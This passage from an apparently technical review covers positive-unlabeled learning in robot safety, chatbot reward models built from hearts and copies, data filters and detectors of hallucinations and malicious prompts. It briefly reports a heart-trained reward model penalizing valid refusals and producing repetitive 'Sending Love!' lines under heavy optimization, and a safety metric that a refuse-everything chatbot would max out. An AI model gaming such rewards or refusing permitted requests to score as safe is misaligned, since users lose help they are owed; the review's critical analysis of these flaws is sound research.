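PUCL's policy has to enter forbidden states before the method can mark them as forbidden. That is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. They fit a model of the robot's motion to the demonstrations and use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. These trajectories serve as examples of forbidden behavior without a robot having to carry them out.

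Their training objective also relies on the demonstrations being optimal. If a small change in trajectory would have earned a demonstrator more reward, a constraint must have prevented it. In simulation, the method learned constraints more accurately and produced safer policies than earlier offline methods, which rely on recordings that may include violations. It still depends on demonstrators giving up reward only because of constraints, and on a motion model trained only on safe behavior.

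Recent work still uses the shortcut that Xu and Denil criticized. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator that also serves as a barrier function, a safety score that limits how fast a robot may approach danger. They assume that all expert data are safe and all the learner's data unsafe, which they call a simplification. Their method reduced collisions in simulated navigation, but the assumption becomes less accurate as the robot improves.

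### When the labeled class is the unsafe one

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) treats unsafe choices as positives. The robot chooses among skills, each a short code for a sequence of ten actions. A choice is labeled positive if a safety violation, such as a fall, follows within ten steps in the demonstration. All other choices are unlabeled, because the robot may already be heading for a later fall. An nnPU classifier learns from these choices to predict the risk of each skill in each state.

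Before acting, the robot runs a search that Zhang and Guo call risk planning. It draws 512 candidate skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and draws the next batch from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to those 64. After six rounds, it picks a skill from the final distribution. The classifier keeps learning from new experience.

With the classes reversed, the dangerous mistake is to miss a positive, so the cautious choice is to overstate π rather than understate it. The labels are also biased toward obvious cases, since a choice just before a fall gets a label while an earlier one that made the fall probable goes unlabeled. This bias violates SCAR again and could hide the early stages of an accident.

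Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots. Their summary score is 1,000 times the average reward per step, divided by the number of violations, so higher is better. Recovery RL switches to a separate safe policy when it predicts danger, SMBPO uses a learned model of the environment to avoid unsafe states, and CPQ penalizes unsafe choices during training.

| Robot | Risk planning | Recovery RL | SMBPO | CPQ |
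|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 | 13.12 | 28.68 | 11.80 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 | 146.30 | 147.00 | 92.25 |
| Hopper | 8.86 | 7.10 | 5.74 | 6.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

These are averages of three runs, and the lead on the humanoid is too small to mean much. Removing the risk classifier made performance much worse on the two robots where Zhang and Guo tested this. However, they did not compare nnPU with an ordinary classifier that counts unlabeled choices as safe, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from PU learning.

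Other recent methods also start from labeled bad behavior. *SafeMIL* (2025) combines a few trajectories known to be undesirable with many unlabeled ones, and *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses undesirable trajectories to learn a cost model for safe imitation. A team with both undesirable trajectories and safe demonstrations has labels for both classes. Xu and Denil give a training objective that would use both together with unlabeled experience, but they did not test it.

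## One-sided feedback and trusted text in training language models

Chatbot users, like robot demonstrators, mostly mark what they approve of. A user who likes an answer may copy it or tap a heart, but most users give no feedback whether they liked it or not. Developers have the same kind of data earlier in training, when they have a small collection of text they trust and a much larger, unchecked crawl of the web. In both cases, developers usually treat the unlabeled data as negative.

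### Hearts and silence

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that predicts how much people like a response. Reward models usually learn from paid annotators, so free reactions from users are an attractive substitute.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used heart reactions to its chatbot's messages to train a reward model called P[Love]. About 0.1 percent of the messages receive a heart. The team labeled those messages 1 and all others 0, then trained the model on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts.

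This model needs no PU correction to forecast hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Treating a missing heart as evidence of a bad response causes problems, because hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users rarely give one to a refusal, even a correct one. P[Love] therefore penalized some valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward.

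In a live test, the chatbot trained with the largest weight on P[Love] received 28 percent more hearts, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Heavy optimization also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Meta collected thumbs-down reactions too, which could have supplied some explicit negatives.

### Modeling the chance that a user responds

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a lack of feedback as missing information. In its model, a user copies a response only if they like it and act on it. Let f(x) be the probability that a user likes response x, and e(x) the probability that they act. The probability of a copy is f(x) × e(x), so e(x) is the propensity score.

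Users often copy good factual answers into a document but rarely copy replies from casual conversations. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| Response | Users like | Copied if liked | Copied overall | Liked among those not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 60% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| Conversation | 80% | 5% | 4% | 79% |

A reward model that counts silence as dislike would prefer the factual answers, although users like the conversation more.

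The method, ImplicitRM, sorts responses into four groups by whether the user likes them and whether the user acts. A copied response certainly belongs to the "liked, acted" group. For any other response, the probabilities are:

- liked, did not act: f(1 − e)/(1 − fe);
- disliked, acted: (1 − f)e/(1 − fe);
- disliked, did not act: (1 − f)(1 − e)/(1 − fe).

"Acted" in the disliked group means that the user would have copied a response they liked. One network estimates f and another estimates e. In each round, ImplicitRM computes the group probabilities from the current estimates, holds them fixed, and updates both networks. The preference network minimizes the average of

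−w log f(x) − (1 − w) log(1 − f(x)),

where w is 1 for a copied response and the "liked, did not act" probability for any other. The propensity network has a matching objective, with the "disliked, acted" probability in place of the "liked, did not act" one. This is the same kind of expectation-maximization as SAR-EM, and its formula for hidden positives is identical.

### If the response model is wrong

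Wang and colleagues prove that the objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This condition cannot be checked from the logs because, as with any biased labels, they determine only the product f × e. For the conversation, f = 0.2 and e = 0.2 fit the 4 percent copy rate as well as the true values do, so training, like SAR-EM, could stop at either pair.

SAR-EM lets the propensity depend only on chosen features, but ImplicitRM gives both networks the same input and design. The objective doesn't determine which network represents preference. If both start with equal outputs, training moves them together toward the square root of the copy rate. This is 0.55 for factual answers and 0.2 for conversation, so the ranking is still reversed.

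Underestimating the propensity is the dangerous error, as it was with the certificates. An estimate of 0.3 instead of 0.5 for factual answers would make all of them appear to be liked.

### Tests with simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues used three datasets with known ratings, split each at its median rating into liked and disliked responses, and hid labels to imitate user feedback. HelpSteer has ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of the severity of harm. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. LaGAM is a recent PU method, and SelectMix is a general method for noisy labels.

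| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| uPU | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
| nnPU | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| LaGAM | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
| SelectMix | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, but nnPU achieved more than four fifths of ImplicitRM's improvement on the first two. The choice of method matters less when users give more feedback. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over counting every non-response as a dislike was about 0.65 when users responded to 10 percent of the responses they liked, and 0.10 when they responded to 90 percent.

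The simulation does not test the problem that motivated the method. It sets the chance that a user acts on a response to 0.5^(1 − y), where y is 1 for a liked response and 0 for a disliked one. Users therefore act on every liked response, and the simulation then hides some of those labels at random. With two-way labels, every liked response has the same chance of being copied, which is SCAR. Users never copy disliked responses, so whether they act on them does not affect the data.

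One ablation is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues removed the "liked, did not act" group, so that every uncopied response counted as disliked. This makes the preference objective the same as the simplest method's, but the ablated version had an R² of 0.685 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.554 for the simplest method. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage must come from something other than the preference objective, such as tuning.

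They then used the reward models to train chatbots for safety and had another language model judge the results. On the HarmBench test, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave safe responses 83.8 percent of the time when silence counted as dislike, 90.6 percent with LaGAM and 92.6 percent with ImplicitRM. The judge counted refusals as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The tests did not measure whether the chatbots stayed helpful.

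These labels also differ from those in real logs. In the safety data, a simulated user "likes" a response because it is less harmful. A real user who asks for malware may copy the harmful answer and ignore the refusal, so treating copied responses as verified positives would put harmful answers in the positive class.

### PU estimators in preference training

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* applies the uPU risk directly to training a model that writes medical reports. A positive is a medical finding that is present, and a finding the report does not mention is unlabeled. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of X-rays, and at least one of them saw an enlarged heart in 32. The original reports for 14 of those 32 did not mention it.

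The PU-DPO method edits a draft report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. Ordinary preference training would favor the omission whenever the original report did not mention the finding. The uPU correction offsets this bias. With 30 percent of the mentions hidden at random, the model still reported about 76 percent of true findings, while a model trained without the correction missed more findings as the hidden share grew.

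Five radiologists had labeled 500 test images, which gave a rare chance to check SCAR on real reports. Labeled and omitted cases looked alike for fluid around the lungs and for collapsed lung tissue, but not for enlarged hearts, where the PU correction recovered no more omitted cases than uncorrected training did. The test set was too small to establish consistent gains for the other findings.

Other work uses the same kind of data without the estimator. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checks language models that judge other models' answers. The positives are comparisons with a human-verified preference, and the unlabeled data are comparisons that only the language model has judged. The method matches a chosen fraction of the unlabeled comparisons to the verified ones by similarity, and reverses the judge's verdict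 on those that match poorly.

They point out that people review selectively, often choosing fluent or important answers. But their proof assumes that the verified comparisons are representative of all positives, and that m is no larger than the share of positives. If the judge is right 80 percent of the time and m is 0.6, even perfect matching would leave 40 percent of verdicts to be reversed, and half of those verdicts would have been correct.

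*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) treats a large model's answer as the positive example and a small model's attempts as unlabeled. The small model scores its attempts by comparing them with that answer.

### Filters trained on trusted text

Developers filter web text before training a language model on it. A common filter learns to separate trusted documents from raw web pages, then keeps the pages that score highest. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, replicates the filter used for Google's PaLM model. The replicated filter's positive examples come from Wikipedia, books and the OpenWebText collection, and its negative examples come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

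Most filters of this kind treat unlabeled text as negative. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on building an Arabic model, labels raw crawl text low quality because nobody has curated it. But *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that RefinedWeb, a web collection often used as the low-quality class, contains a substantial amount of well-formed text.

This changes the meaning of the cut-off. With equal numbers of trusted and raw documents, an ideal classifier gives a document the score H/(H + F), where H and F are its frequencies in trusted and raw text. If the trusted documents were a random sample of all acceptable text, this would equal

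p(y = 1 | x) / (p(y = 1 | x) + π).

A cut-off of 0.5 would then accept any document whose chance of being acceptable exceeds π, the share of the crawl that is acceptable. If that share is 20 percent, a document with a 21 percent chance passes, but if it is 90 percent, a document with an 89 percent chance fails.

Keeping a fixed top share of the crawl avoids this cut-off, but the developer then has to choose the share without knowing π. If half of the crawl is acceptable and the developer keeps the top tenth, the filter discards at least 80 percent of the acceptable text.

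Trusted collections aren't random samples either, so acceptable pages in a dialect or format that the collection lacks get low scores, just as the uncertified database repairs did. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter for Somali text that uses no negative examples. The filter scores each document by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in 2,221 longer Wikipedia articles, and drops the lowest 15 percent. It dropped 20.6 percent of the Wikipedia documents but only 5.8 percent of those from one web crawl.

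A quality filter can also favor a document for its style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. The FineWeb-Edu filter would have accepted about 7 percent of them after rejecting the original versions. That filter was trained on a language model's ratings of educational value, which covered both good and bad text, so having labels for both does not remove this weakness.

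Some developers choose their negatives more carefully. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes random web documents as the standard choice and also tries "hard negatives", which score between the 50th and 75th percentiles on an earlier classifier. If half of the web text were acceptable and the earlier classifier ranked it perfectly, all of these hard negatives would be acceptable. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes retraining a filter on the positives and negatives that its previous version identified. As in other two-step methods, this can spread early mistakes.

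### Why these filters still help

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on web text filtered to different degrees. With most trusted collections, stricter filtering improved accuracy on school science questions. But it often made the models worse at predicting the trusted text.

This happens because the filter scores documents by the ratio H/F, which is high for documents that are common in trusted text and rare on the web. The filter therefore also rejects documents that resemble the more web-like part of the trusted collection. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one collection into tenths by score, strict filtering improved predictions on the top tenth and made them much worse on the bottom tenth.

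They regard this as useful, because trusted text that resembles the web is probably of lower quality. In one test, they filtered the web to create a trusted set large enough to train on, then used that set to filter the web again. Training on the top 1 percent from the second filter gave 53.8 percent accuracy, versus 50.1 percent for the trusted set. These results show that the selected text helps with benchmark questions, but not that the rejected text was unacceptable.

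Labeling both positive and negative examples may work better than treating raw text as negative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier trained on several hundred thousand labeled documents, with extra examples of rare formats. Filtering with this classifier gave 1.35 times the compute efficiency of a widely used filter trained to distinguish trusted text from raw text. The comparison changed more than the labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having verified negatives.

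### Detectors trained on unlabeled traffic

Deployed models generate unchecked prompts and answers, which researchers have used to train detectors. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) looks for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It treats unlabeled answers as a mixture of true and false ones, as in PU learning, but has no verified training sample for either class.

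HaloScope takes the model's internal representation of each answer and finds the directions in which the answers vary most. It marks answers that lie far out along those directions as probably false, then trains a classifier on these guesses. The method relies on false answers being unusual. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUC was 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on the correct labels. However, Du and colleagues used 100 labeled answers to choose settings, and the unlabeled data came from only about 510 questions.

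*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to malicious prompts that combine images and text. Rewording harmless prompts raised their raw scores, but the classifier trained in the second step still separated them from malicious ones. When 0.5 percent of the unlabeled prompts were malicious, the average AUC over three tests was 0.93 or 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.89 for asking GPT-5.4 directly.

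In one test, the unlabeled data contained a single malicious prompt, and the AUC was still 0.88. Because one example provides very little information about malicious prompts, much of the performance probably came from the model's existing representations and the 100 labeled prompts used to choose settings.

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) adds a small set of labeled examples to HaloScope's unlabeled mixture, so it is closer to semi-supervised learning. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector trained only on correct statements typically cannot succeed, but that labeled false statements make detection possible for a very broad class of problems. The impossibility result, like Natarajan's results on learning from positives alone, does not cover learners that also have an unlabeled mixture.

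The table separates methods that correct for hidden positives from those that only share the data structure.

| Method | Verified class | Plausibly a random sample? | PU estimator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P[Love], Han and colleagues | Responses with hearts | No | No |
| ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues | Copied responses | In the simulation, but not in real logs | Yes, with estimated propensities |
| PU-DPO | Findings that reports mention | For some findings | Yes, uPU |
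| Auditing judges, Zhang and colleagues | Human-verified preferences | No | No, matching by similarity |
| Trusted-text filters | Curated text | No | No |
| HaloScope, Du and colleagues | Neither, apart from 100 answers for tuning | Does not apply | No |
| VLMGuard, Fang and colleagues | Neither, apart from 100 prompts for tuning | Does not apply | No |
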